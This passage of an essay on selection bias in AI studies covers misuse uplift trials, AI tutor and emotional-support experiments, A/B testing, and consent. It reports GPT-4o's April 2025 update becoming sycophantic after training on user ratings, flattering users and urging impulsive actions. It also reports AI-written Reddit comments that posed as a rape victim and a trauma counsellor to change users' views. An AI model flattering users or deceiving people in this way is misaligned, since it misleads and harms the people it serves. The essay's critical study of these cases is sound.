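The difference is statistically significant at the 0.05 level only among the people who attended. Comparing only attendees may better show what AI does for someone persistent. But people decided whether to attend after they knew which group they were in, so this comparison loses some of the protection of random assignment. The researchers rightly treated the comparison of everyone assigned to a group as the main result.

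Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI came to think it was helping less. If the same happens among software developers, those who refuse to work without AI may be overestimating what they would lose.

### Paid volunteers as stand-ins for people who intend harm

Like other misuse studies, the Boston trial used volunteers in place of people who would use AI to cause harm. It also excluded anyone who refused to follow the laboratory's safety rules. Its results apply less well to malicious users if the differences between them and the volunteers would change the effect of AI.

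One such difference is motivation. Apart from their pay, the participants had no personal reason to want the tasks to succeed, and they were not allowed to study the subject outside their sessions. Someone determined to cause harm could work for longer, seek help from other people and keep trying different AI systems, which suggests that the trial understates what a malicious user could achieve. But the trial also provided a fully equipped laboratory, which few such people would have, and used AI models without the safety classifiers that screen public systems for dangerous requests. These differences suggest that it overstates what a malicious user could achieve.

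Even if AI multiplied everyone's chance of success by the same amount, the increase in risk would depend on how skilled people were to begin with. Suppose AI makes success 1.4 times as likely. To use invented starting chances, someone at 5% would rise to 7%, a gain of 2 percentage points, while someone at 50% would rise to 70%, a gain of 20. Researchers therefore need to know how skilled malicious users are as well as how much AI helps volunteers.

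The trial provides some evidence that the effect does not depend strongly on background. On the one task with enough successes to analyse, the researchers found no clear sign that the effect varied with prior experience of biology or AI, or with scores on a reasoning test. But this was a small exploratory comparison among mostly students, and it could easily have missed a real difference. It also could not test whether the effect varied with motivation or intent.

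Another study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), used the word "novice" for two groups with different backgrounds who did biology tasks on a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, while 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding tasks, usually one each. Because the two groups did different kinds of task, any difference in how much AI helped them could come from the people or from the tasks.

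The Boston result is also out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, examines the participants' conversations with AI. It finds that the mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models don't make, and handled poorly written requests much worse. It concludes that future trials could find more uplift.

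If newer models require less skill from the user, it may matter less that the volunteers were students with four hours of training in using AI. Differences in persistence and access to equipment would remain. The Active Site researchers say their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, and a null result from 153 paid volunteers using older models is weak evidence that a current model would not help a determined person.

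## When the effect of an AI system depends on having chosen it

Developers who refuse to work without AI leave a gap in a trial's data. Choice can also bias a trial in which nobody refuses or drops out, because an AI system may work better for people who want it. People who choose AI may differ from others in ways that make it more useful or pleasant for them, and getting what they chose may itself improve their experience.

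An employer planning to extend a tool from volunteers to all staff needs to know why the volunteers benefited. If they differ from other staff in ways that make the tool more useful to them, the others will benefit less however the employer introduces it. If choosing the tool is itself part of what helps, the employer could keep some of the benefit by letting staff decide whether to use it.

### A human or an AI listener

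*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments. Participants recalled an emotional event from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI chatbot or with another participant, who was a stranger. About two thirds chose the chatbot. The researchers then randomly assigned each person, regardless of preference, to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. Participants knew which partner they had. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o in the first experiment and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the second. Human listeners got the same instructions as the AI to be supportive and empathetic.

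Of the 944 people in the analysis, 616 had chosen AI. Among them, those who got AI were 1.22 points more satisfied on a 7-point scale than those who got a human. They also enjoyed the conversation more, felt more empathy from their partner and were more eager to continue. Among the 328 people who had chosen a human, those who got AI gave higher ratings only for satisfaction. That difference was 0.52 points and was statistically significant only when the researchers combined the two experiments.

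AI's average advantage in satisfaction therefore depends on how many people would choose it. In this sample it was:

0.65 × 1.22 + 0.35 × 0.52 ≈ 1.0 points

If only 30% of a population would choose AI, the same calculation gives an advantage of about 0.7. A trial that enrolled only people who wanted an AI listener would report 1.2, overstating the advantage for both populations.

People who had chosen AI were about 0.8 points more satisfied with it than people who had wanted a human and got AI. Another AI model rated how empathetic the chatbot's replies were, and its ratings did not differ between the two groups. So the gap probably came from how people experienced the replies, although the replies may have differed in ways other than empathy.

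The experiments cannot fully separate the two reasons why choice might matter. Before the conversation, people who chose AI already considered it less judgmental than a human and better at giving advice, so they may have been better suited to it. Random assignment decided who got their choice, but changing whether a person got their choice also changed their partner. No comparison in the data holds the person and the partner fixed and varies only whether the person chose that partner.

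People who talked to a human gave similar ratings whether they had wanted a human or an AI. This is evidence against the idea that people generally give higher ratings because they got what they asked for. If disappointment strongly lowered ratings, those who had wanted an AI should have rated their human listeners lower, unless they were also more generous raters.

Shi and colleagues excluded 23% of the people in the human condition (counting listeners) and 11% of those in the AI condition, because a partner left, the technology failed or someone sent too few messages. The software also moved people to the AI condition if it could not find them a human partner within three minutes. These moves happened before people learned who their partner would be, so disappointment could not have caused them. The results changed little when the researchers included everyone who had talked to their assigned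 partner. A larger limitation is that the human partner was always a stranger, whereas many people would turn to a friend.

Preferences also changed quickly. After the conversation, 70% of people who had talked to AI said they would choose it over a human stranger next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. So a pilot that gives reluctant people a good first experience may change who volunteers for the next trial.

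### A month of daily conversations

Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. The share of participants who said they would choose AI for talking about personal issues rose from 25% at the start to 32% at the end, while the share who said they would choose a human fell from 82% to 77% (participants could pick both).

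The study had no group without AI, so it cannot show how much of the overall change came from using ChatGPT. The comparison between topics is stronger evidence. The share choosing AI rose by 12 percentage points among people who discussed personal topics and by 10 points among those who picked their own topics, but fell by 1 point among those who discussed non-personal topics.

Even this comparison relies on a selected group. The analysis includes 981 (39%) of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The researchers removed 644 people for missing daily tasks and 101 for using the chatbot too little, and those removed may well include the people who liked the chatbot least. Before the conversations began, 32% of the analysed people in the personal group favoured AI, compared with 20% in the non-personal group. Random assignment would rarely produce such a large gap between groups of around 300. The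 researchers adjusted for people's initial preferences, but uneven losses could have left the groups different in other ways.

### Preference trials

Medical researchers can study the effects of choice with a design called the doubly randomised, or two-stage, preference trial. They first randomly divide participants into a group that chooses its treatment and a group that does not. They then randomly assign treatments to the participants in the second group.

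Suppose a trial compares AI and human listeners (the numbers here are invented). In the group that chooses a listener, 60% pick AI and rate the conversation 6.0 on average, and 40% pick a human and rate it 5.0. In the group that is assigned a listener, the average rating is 5.4 for AI and 4.7 for a human.

Because the first lottery makes the two groups alike, about 60% of the people assigned to AI would have picked it. If they rate it 6.0, as the choosers did, the other 40% must have rated it:

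(5.4 − 0.6 × 6.0) / 0.4 = 4.5

By the same method, people who would have picked AI but were assigned a human rated the conversation (4.7 − 0.4 × 5.0) / 0.6 = 4.5. These four averages give several effects:

| Effect | In the example | Assumption beyond random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment effect: AI instead of a human, for everyone | 5.4 − 4.7 = 0.7 | None |
| Offer of a choice: choosing group against assigned group, half of which gets AI | 5.6 − 5.05 = 0.55 | None |
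| Selection effect: people who prefer AI against people who prefer a human, averaged over both partners | 5.25 − 4.75 = 0.5 | The act of choosing does not change ratings |
| Preference effect: preferred partner against the other one, averaged over both kinds of people | 5.5 − 4.5 = 1.0 | The act of choosing does not change ratings |

A survey of people who had all picked their own partner would show a 1-point advantage for AI (6.0 against 5.0), but the treatment effect is 0.7 points.

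The assumption in the last two rows is demanding because it rules out one reason why choice might matter. Suppose that choosing AI adds 0.3 points to the rating. People who prefer AI but get it by lottery would then rate it 5.7, and the remaining 40% must have rated it 4.95, not 4.5. An error of 0.3 in the first group's rating therefore becomes an error of 0.45 in the second's. The error grows as the choice becomes more lopsided, because the final step divides by the share of people who picked the less popular option.

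Researchers can test the assumption by asking the assigned group what they would prefer, then comparing people who chose AI with people who wanted it and got it by lottery. Shi and colleagues' experiments are in effect the assigned half of such a trial, and adding a group that always got its choice would have completed it. However, people may resent stating a preference that the researchers then ignore.

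Preferences can affect physical outcomes as well as ratings. *Taking a chance*, an analysis of preference designs, describes a weight-loss trial in which they affected weight, cholesterol and insulin levels. But *Examining the influence of treatment preferences on attrition, adherence and outcomes*, the plan for another such trial, calls the findings on how preferences affect dropout, adherence and results inconsistent. It suggests that differences in how researchers assign treatments and measure preferences may explain why.

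These trials also need many participants. According to *Estimation of treatment preference effects in clinical trials*, particularly small ones cannot estimate the effects reliably. They also still lose people who refuse random assignment. *A scoping review on two-stage randomized preference trial* describes an alternative that gives people with a preference the treatment they want and randomises only the rest. This keeps more people in the study but provides no randomised comparison for those with a preference.

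### Being offered a tool and using it

People given access to an AI tool can still decide whether to use it. The intention-to-treat effect of offering it therefore includes people who ignore it. The complier effect is the average effect on people who use the tool because they were offered it, and who would not have used it otherwise:

complier effect = intention-to-treat effect / (share using the tool when offered it − share using it when not offered it)

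Suppose a university offers an AI tutor to a randomly chosen half of a large class. A fifth of the students are keen. They would score 75 in the exam without the tutor, but they use it if offered and score 80. The others never open it and score 60 either way.

| | Keen students (20%) | Other students (80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not offered the tutor | 75 | 60 | 63 |
| Offered the tutor | 80 | 60 | 64 |

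The intention-to-treat effect is 1 point. Dividing it by the difference in use, 20% minus 0%, gives a complier effect of 5 points, which is the true gain among keen students. If the university instead compared users with non-users among the students offered the tutor, it would find a gap of 20 points, 15 of which existed before anyone used the tutor.

The division works under four conditions:

- The offer must be random, and it must change how many people use the tool.
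- It must affect results only through use. This is the exclusion restriction, and it fails if, for example, the offer also leads teachers to set more homework.
- Nobody may avoid the tool because they were offered it when they would otherwise have used it.
- One student's use must not affect another's result, as it might if friends share the tutor's answers.

When students who aren't offered the AI tutor can find a similar tool elsewhere, the difference in use between the two groups shrinks. If 30% of students with the offer and 10% of those without it use a tutor, the researchers must divide the offer's effect by the difference, 0.2.

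*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), a study of students learning to write mathematical proofs, provides data for this calculation. The researchers randomly assigned 75 students to get access to an AI system earlier than 78 others. During the early-access period, 59 of the 75 used it and none of the 78 did. Early access raised homework scores by 2.56 points, so the complier effect is 2.56 / (59/75), or about 3.3 points. The margin of error grows in proportion, giving a range of 0.2 to 6.3 points. Early access made no significant difference to scores on an exam taken without AI, so the homework gain may reflect help with the homework more than learning.

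A complier effect still describes a self-selected group. In the invented example, the effect is 5 points for the keen students, and the data don't show how the tutor would affect the other 80% if the university made them use it.

### What the tutor trials measured

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The researchers randomly chose year groups in each school to use Khan Academy, an online practice platform, in their remedial mathematics sessions. The platform included Khanmigo, an AI tutor that gives hints and asks questions but does not give answers. The other year groups continued their usual remedial work, which often included practice software without an AI tutor.

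In the second year, assignment to the programme raised test scores by 0.084 standard deviations. A gain of 0.1 would move a student from the middle of the group past about 4% of the others. On average, students in the chosen year groups spent about 60% of the year in remedial sessions, since many left once their results improved. Dividing 0.084 by that share gives an implied effect of 0.14 standard deviations for a full year in the programme.

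Khan Academy's founder chose to "anchor on" this figure (Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*). It is a fair estimate for students who stay all year, if those who leave keep no benefit. But it comes from the better of the two years, and the same calculation over both years gives 0.09. A school district deciding whether to buy the programme should expect something closer to the intention-to-treat effect, because some of its students will leave the sessions too.

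These figures don't measure the effect of using the AI tutor. Although 96% of students messaged Khanmigo at least once, the median student did so on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Counting everyone who ever sent a message as a user would make the complier effect almost equal to the intention-to-treat effect, although most of them hardly used the tutor.

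Dividing the effect by the number of weekly chats gives 0.04 standard deviations per chat, which Oreopoulos and Low consider hard to believe. The programme also added about 30 minutes of practice a week, so assignment could raise scores without any conversation with the tutor. This violates the exclusion restriction, which the division relies on. The gains were similar to those earlier research found for Khan Academy without AI, which suggests that most of them came from practice.

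The researchers kept students in the analysis after they left the remedial sessions. Students left because their scores had risen, so analysing only those who stayed would have excluded many of the programme's successes. When the researchers tried that restriction, the remaining programme students had significantly lower starting scores than the remaining comparison students. This selection would make the programme look worse, which is the opposite of the usual bias in studies of keen users.

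A trial at the University of Maryland found that access to an AI tutor lowered students' grades. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) studied 2,379 students and 30 instructors. Half the instructors were randomly chosen to add the tutor to their courses. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access reduced final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation on the course website by 0.90. Another version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, estimates that access lowered grades by 0.29 standard deviations across all courses, which was not significant at the 0.05 level.

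Only about 15% of students with access ever used the tutor, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the whole effect came through use, the complier effect across all courses would be:

−0.29 / 0.15 ≈ −1.9 standard deviations

That would move a student from the middle of the class to roughly the bottom 3%, in many cases after one conversation with a chatbot. The figure for sections of the same course would be even more extreme if use there was similar.

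*AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) argues that if the effect is real, access to the tutor must have influenced grades by some route other than students' use of it. For example, instructors might have run their courses differently once they had access. The effect could also be due to chance, because with only 30 instructors, a few strict markers in one group could noticeably change its average. The trial therefore gives little evidence about how the tutor affects the students who use it. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) quotes the university's provost as saying that the trial had produced no "clear findings".

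Other tutors have given better results. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain of 0.32 standard deviations (margin of error 0.06 to 0.59), mostly in supervised exams on paper. Instructors had designed the AI tools for their own classes, so the difference from the Maryland result may come from the tools, the instructors or how much students used the tools.

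### Keen users and the whole class

Reports on AI tutors often compare users with non-users. Iowa State University's *AI tutor supports student learning* describes a course in which about 40% of students chose to use one. Their final grades were 4.6 percentage points higher than non-users' grades, and the gap was 9.1 points for students who used the tutor at least four times. These frequent users may already have been doing better, like the employees who joined the Illinois wellness scheme, so the larger gap may not be evidence that the tutor works.

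Comparing students with similar backgrounds only partly corrects for self-selection. In Arizona, 6,000 middle-school students had access to Goblins, a mathematics website with an AI tutor. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) points out that the more frequent users may have been more motivated to practise. About half the students reached that level of use, but only 6% used the site for half an hour a week, a more common recommendation. Education researchers call this the five-percent problem, after the rough share of students who use such software as its makers recommend.

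Even a correct estimate of the effect on keen users is a poor guide to the average effect on a class. If 5% of students use an AI tutor as recommended and gain 0.3 standard deviations, and the rest gain nothing, the average gain is 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 standard deviations. Oreopoulos told the news organisation Chalkbeat that the technology is "ready to go" for a keen student who wants a good tutor, but that most students don't use it that way.

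If a school made everyone use the tutor, the effect on keen students might not carry over to reluctant ones, who may type the shortest answer that lets them continue. Shi and colleagues' results also suggest that people who did not want an AI partner may get less from a good one. To measure the effect of compulsory use, researchers would have to assign it at random.

When a tool is already open to everyone, researchers can instead randomly choose whom to encourage to use it. Gallegos did this in *Guidance Over Adoption* with an AI study assistant for econometrics students in Chile. Dividing the effect of the encouragement by the extra use it causes gives the complier effect, which is the assistant's effect on students who use it because they were encouraged. This excludes the keenest students, who would use the assistant anyway, and those who ignore the encouragement.

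## A/B tests on live products

A company running an A/B test doesn't ask anyone to take part, so it avoids the refusals that affect other trials. But the result still depends on who uses the product during the test and whose reactions the company can record.

### Who ends up in the data

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes a well-known Facebook experiment that followed the usual steps of an A/B test. For a week in January 2012, researchers hid some of the positive or negative posts in people's news feeds to see whether this changed what those people wrote.

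| Step | In the Facebook experiment | Who or what goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | People who viewed Facebook in English | Users of other languages |
| Visiting during the test | People who opened their news feed that week | Occasional users |
| Entering the analysis | People who posted at least one status update | People who read without posting |
| Choice of measure | Share of positive and negative words in their posts | Feelings they did not write about |

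The experiment covered 689,003 people, about 620,000 of whom posted something. Analysing only those who posted could bias the results, because hiding posts might affect who posts. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about 3% fewer words than their comparison group, so the researchers compared the percentage of positive words instead of the number. That percentage fell by only 0.1 percentage points, from roughly 5%.

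If the change had led 1% of people to post nothing that week, and those people normally used twice as many positive words as everyone else, the average use of positive words would have fallen by about 0.05 points. That is half the reported effect, without any change in how the others wrote. There is no evidence that this happened, and the assumed difference is large, but the reported effect is so small that losing even a few people matters.

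The same problem arises when users leave a product because they dislike a change. Suppose 100 people try a new version of a chatbot. Eighty would rate it 8 out of 10 and twenty would rate it 3, an average of 7. If ten of the unhappy users leave before rating it, the average among the other 90 is 7.4. If the old version averages 7.2, the company would then replace it with a worse one. Comparing how many people in each group still use the chatbot would give some warning.

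Companies can also mislead themselves by looking only at people who click. If 1,000 people see each of two vaccine adverts, advert A might get 20 clicks and 10 bookings, and advert B 100 clicks and 30 bookings. Half of the people who click on A book, compared with 30% for B, but B produces three times as many bookings. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads*, a test of real vaccine adverts in six countries, used clicks to sign-up sites to measure people's intention to get vaccinated. A rate of clicks per view includes everyone who saw the advert, but it doesn't measure how many of them got vaccinated.

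If the company offers a new version only to people who have signed up for a beta programme or early access, some selection happens before the test begins. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison among those people. But they have chosen to try unfinished software, so they may forgive faults that would annoy others, or notice changes that others would miss. This makes them more useful for finding faults than for predicting how the average user will react.

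### Heavy users and short tests

Frequent users are more likely than others to visit during a short test. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, give the example of a website with 200 users, half of whom visit every day, while the other half have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test would include about 150 people, and two thirds of them would be daily users. For someone with a chance *p* of visiting each day, and a test that lasts *k* days:

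chance of appearing in the test = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

This can reverse the result of a test. Suppose a chatbot has 3,000 daily users and 7,000 who visit about once a week, with a one in seven chance on any day. The company tests a change that makes answers shorter. On a 100-point scale, it raises daily users' satisfaction by 10 points and lowers weekly users' by 5. The average effect on all users is:

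0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5 points

In a one-week test, every daily user appears, but only 66% of weekly users do (1 − (6/7)^7). The average effect among those who appear is +0.9 points, so the company would adopt a change that makes its users less satisfied on average.

| Length of test | Weekly users who appear | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,000 | +6.3 |
| 7 days | 4,620 | +0.9 |
| 14 days | 6,190 | −0.1 |
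| 28 days | 6,910 | −0.5 |

If each weekly user always came on the same day of the week, a seven-day test would include all of them and give the right answer.

A longer test doesn't help if the company averages over visits instead of users. Daily users make 21,000 visits a week and weekly users make 7,000, so the average effect per visit is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 5, or about +6.3 points. Although this is the correct average per visit, it is badly wrong as an estimate of the effect on a typical user.

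Heavy-user bias, which comes from leaving out light users, can exaggerate a good or bad effect without changing its sign. This happens with the main measure that Wang and colleagues analyse, which averages each user's outcomes over all the days of the test and counts days without a visit as zero. If a product has many very light users, the bias is roughly inversely proportional to the length of the test, so doubling the length only about halves the bias.

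Their correction uses this pattern to estimate what a very long test would find:

corrected effect = *k* × (estimate from *k* days) − (*k* − 1) × (estimate from *k* − 1 days)

In simulated 14-day tests with a true effect of 0.333, the correction removed nearly all of an average bias of 0.022. When the simulated users also reacted more strongly to the change while it was new, it reduced the bias only from 0.037 to 0.013.

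In the chatbot example, the estimate is +0.905 from seven days of data and +1.229 from six, so the corrected effect is 7 × 0.905 − 6 × 1.229, or about −1.0. This has the right sign but is double the true effect, because the correction assumes a smooth range of users from very light to very heavy, and the example has only two kinds. The correction also assumes that the change doesn't affect how often people visit, so it would not work for a change that drives users away.

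### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT that made it sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model's behaviour was not acceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

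OpenAI had run an A/B test on a small number of users before the release. The test covered thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use, and the users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI's automated evaluations also looked good, but those used to approve releases did not include a specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, though they did not explicitly identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

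The test may have over-represented heavy users, and this selection could have contributed to the favourable result. OpenAI did not publish the test's size or length, or how it chose the users. But a representative sample could have produced the same result, because people often like agreeable answers that are bad for them. Suppose 60% of test users preferred the new version, 55% of all users would have preferred it, and it was better for 40%. Selection would then account for 5 points of the 20-point error, and treating preference as benefit for the other 15.

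The ratings were a particularly weak measure for this update because OpenAI had also used them in training. It had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, a score that training pushes a model to increase. A model trained partly to earn a thumbs-up is likely to do well in a test that counts them, whoever the users are. OpenAI believes that the added signal and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

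In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* notes that many medical trials need much longer follow-up than technology companies' A/B tests provide. Tests of a chatbot that people come to rely on for personal advice may also need longer follow-up.

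Most of the changes OpenAI announced concern what it measures rather than who takes part in its tests. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B results are good, and to give more weight to expert testers.

It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for users who want to give direct feedback before a release. These volunteers would be less typical than the users in an A/B test, but they could explain what bothers them. The expert testers were even less typical, but their feedback came closer to revealing the problem than the A/B test results did.

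### Reaching people who did not volunteer

Companies and researchers who skip individual consent can study people who would never have signed up. The Facebook researchers relied on the company's data use policy, which everyone accepts when creating an account, and described this as informed consent. This approach gave them a sample large enough to detect a very small effect, and because users did not know about the experiment, they had no reason to write differently.

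The study caused an outcry when the researchers published it in 2014. According to *Emotional Contagion*, a chapter of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, critics objected mainly that participants had agreed only to the standard terms of service and that no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, had decided that its review rules did not apply because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, accepted that Facebook did not have to follow the US rules on research with people, but was concerned that it might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

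Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The people who read and answered these comments thought they were talking to humans. The Decoder, a news site, reports that the researchers' accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", which posters award to a commenter who has changed their view, or about one for every 13 comments.

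The Reddit forum's rules banned AI-generated comments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that they had checked every comment for harm. Some of the study's accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers told the AI that the users had given informed consent, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

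Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, disputed that deceiving people in this way was low-risk. Sarah Gilbert, research director of a Cornell lab that studies online communities, argued that the study had harmed the forum itself, because members could no longer trust that they were talking to people. The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher but considered the risks minimal and at first declined to oppose publication. The university later told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

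The experiment's participants were self-selected, even though none had volunteered for it. They had posted on a forum for people willing to hear opposing arguments, and the researchers counted a success only when a poster chose to award a delta for changing their view. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well AI would persuade people who had not asked for a debate.

OpenAI had used a less intrusive method, testing how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts without deceiving its members. This cannot show whether an AI's argument would have changed the original poster's mind. The moderators said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first, and a university spokeswoman told SWI swissinfo.ch that the ethics committee would in future coordinate with online communities before experiments. But communities can refuse, and those that agree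 may be unusual.

### Whether people object to experiments

Companies often change their products for everyone without asking, so it may seem odd to require consent for testing a change on a few users first. OpenAI, for example, released the sycophantic update to all its users without their consent. In a 2019 talk, the bioethicist Michelle Meyer argued that organisations with this kind of control often have an ethical obligation to experiment.

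People sometimes object more to an experiment than to either of the policies it compares. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each participant judged a decision to adopt policy A for everyone, adopt policy B for everyone, or run a randomised experiment comparing them. In a scenario about the design of self-driving cars, 11.5% objected to policy A, 19% to policy B and 28% to the experiment. Across the four studies in which the researchers analysed comments, 18% of those judging an experiment complained about a lack of consent or notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those judging a policy. None of the descriptions had mentioned consent.

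Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a simpler explanation, which is that people may object to an experiment because they object to one of the policies it tests. Suppose a restaurant randomly serves desserts containing either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of people cannot eat dairy and a different 30% cannot eat peanuts, 60% will object to the experiment, even if none of them objects to experiments in general. The figures for self-driving cars fit this explanation, since the objections to the two policies add up to 30.5%.

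Dietvorst and colleagues reanalysed seven of the scenarios and found that people rated the experiments about as highly as the worse of the two policies (3.48 against 3.44 on a 5-point scale). Each participant had rated only one option, so the researchers had to estimate the comparison by pairing ratings from different people. In their own studies (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, *Critical Condition*, 2019), people accepted experiments whenever they accepted every policy being tested, even if the experiment involved deception and was run without consent.

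The original team then asked 1,955 people to rate all three options, which removed the need for pairing. *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020) reports that 24% objected to the experiment but to neither policy. In every scenario except self-driving cars, four of the five, people on average rated the experiment below the policy they personally liked least. The dessert explanation therefore cannot account for all the objections, but participants were divided, with 44% ranking the experiment worst and 37% ranking it best.

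People's aversion to experiments also seems to depend on how researchers describe them. In 2023, Mazar and colleagues reproduced the original result but did not find it consistently in six modified versions, and concluded that the aversion was not robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the modified versions changed so many things at once that nobody can tell which changes mattered.

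These surveys relied on people who had agreed to answer researchers' questions. Meyer and colleagues point out that people who dislike experiments may be less likely to volunteer for them and more likely to drop out. If that also applies to surveys, the real level of objection is higher than these surveys found.

Even if the aversion to experiments is irrational, that only helps to defend experiments whose treatments would be acceptable outside an experiment. Pretending to be a rape victim to win an argument is objectionable whether or not it is part of an experiment.

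### General consent, opt-out and notice afterwards

A company can ask for general consent to testing when people create an account. This covers nearly all users and does not reveal when a test is under way. But people who must agree in order to use a product have little real choice and may not know what they are agreeing to. *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments* (Straub, Burton and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 499 American social media users. Two thirds thought that academics had used fake accounts in experiments, but only 43% thought that academics had posted publicly on users' profiles, although researchers have done both. More respondents (38%) rated participants' awareness of the study as extremely important than any other feature.

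General consent would mean more if people could refuse and keep their accounts, but the company might then lose most potential participants, as the Geneva hospital did when only 23% of patients signed. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article suggested asking forum members whether they would accept deceptive posts for research in general, without telling them when the posts would appear or who would write them. The commenter expected most members to refuse.

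An opt-out usually keeps far more people than an opt-in does, as it did in the Australian vaccination study. If 4% of users opt out and would have reacted to a change 10 points less favourably than the rest, the bias in the average is only 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 points. But many of those who stay may never have seen the setting, which is an ethical weakness. Straub and colleagues report that some users seem to want researchers to leave them out of field experiments entirely. These users can opt out only if they know that experiments take place. Those who do opt out still get whichever version the company adopts, and the company will have chosen it without data on them.

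Telling people about a test afterwards lets them behave normally during it. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* suggests this when advance notice might distort an experiment, especially one that involves deception or a sensitive topic. The practice seems to be uncommon. Straub and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 30% of papers mention it. It also can't protect someone who has already confided in a fake trauma counsellor.

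Telling people about an experiment afterwards can bias the result if they can then withdraw their data. People who learn that an AI changed their mind may be more embarrassed than those who talked to a human, and so withdraw more often. The remaining groups would then no longer be comparable. Researchers could reduce this risk by letting people decide about their data before telling them which group they were in.

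In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst argues that people who take part in a study are providing a service and must know about the risks, even low ones. If that rule applied to every A/B test, a company would have to explain an experiment before changing the colour of a button. General consent with a visible opt-out seems enough when a company could reasonably give either version to everyone. Experiments that deceive people or deliberately try to change their moods or opinions require individual consent, even though the researchers will then learn only about the people who agree.

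## Conversations and ratings that users agree to share

Ordinary chatbot conversations are better evidence than red teaming of how often failures happen. But a developer can study a conversation closely only if it still has the text and its terms allow that use, which depends largely on what users and their employers choose.

### What the settings allow

As of December 2026, data sharing is on by default for personal accounts, though users can turn it off, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. In 2025 Anthropic told users of its consumer products that to keep using Claude, they would have to choose whether to let it train models on their chats. Requiring a choice addresses the bias caused by people who never answer, who accounted for almost all the missing consent forms in the Dutch tissue trial, but not the bias caused by people who refuse.

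| Conversation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat on a personal account | May use it to improve models unless the user opts out | May use it to improve models if the user allows it |
| Temporary or incognito chat | Doesn't use it to improve models, but may keep it for 30 days for safety | Doesn't use it to improve models |
| Deleted chat | Removes it within 30 days, with some exceptions | Removes it within 30 days and doesn't use it in future training |
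| Business account or API (direct access for software) | Doesn't train on it by default | Doesn't train on it without permission |

These settings mainly govern training, and the companies have separate rules for safety. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says that the company may use a conversation for safety research if its classifiers flag it, even if the user has opted out. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* adds that the company may keep flagged conversations for up to two years. The company can therefore study some conversations from users who opted out, but mostly those with problems its classifiers can already detect.

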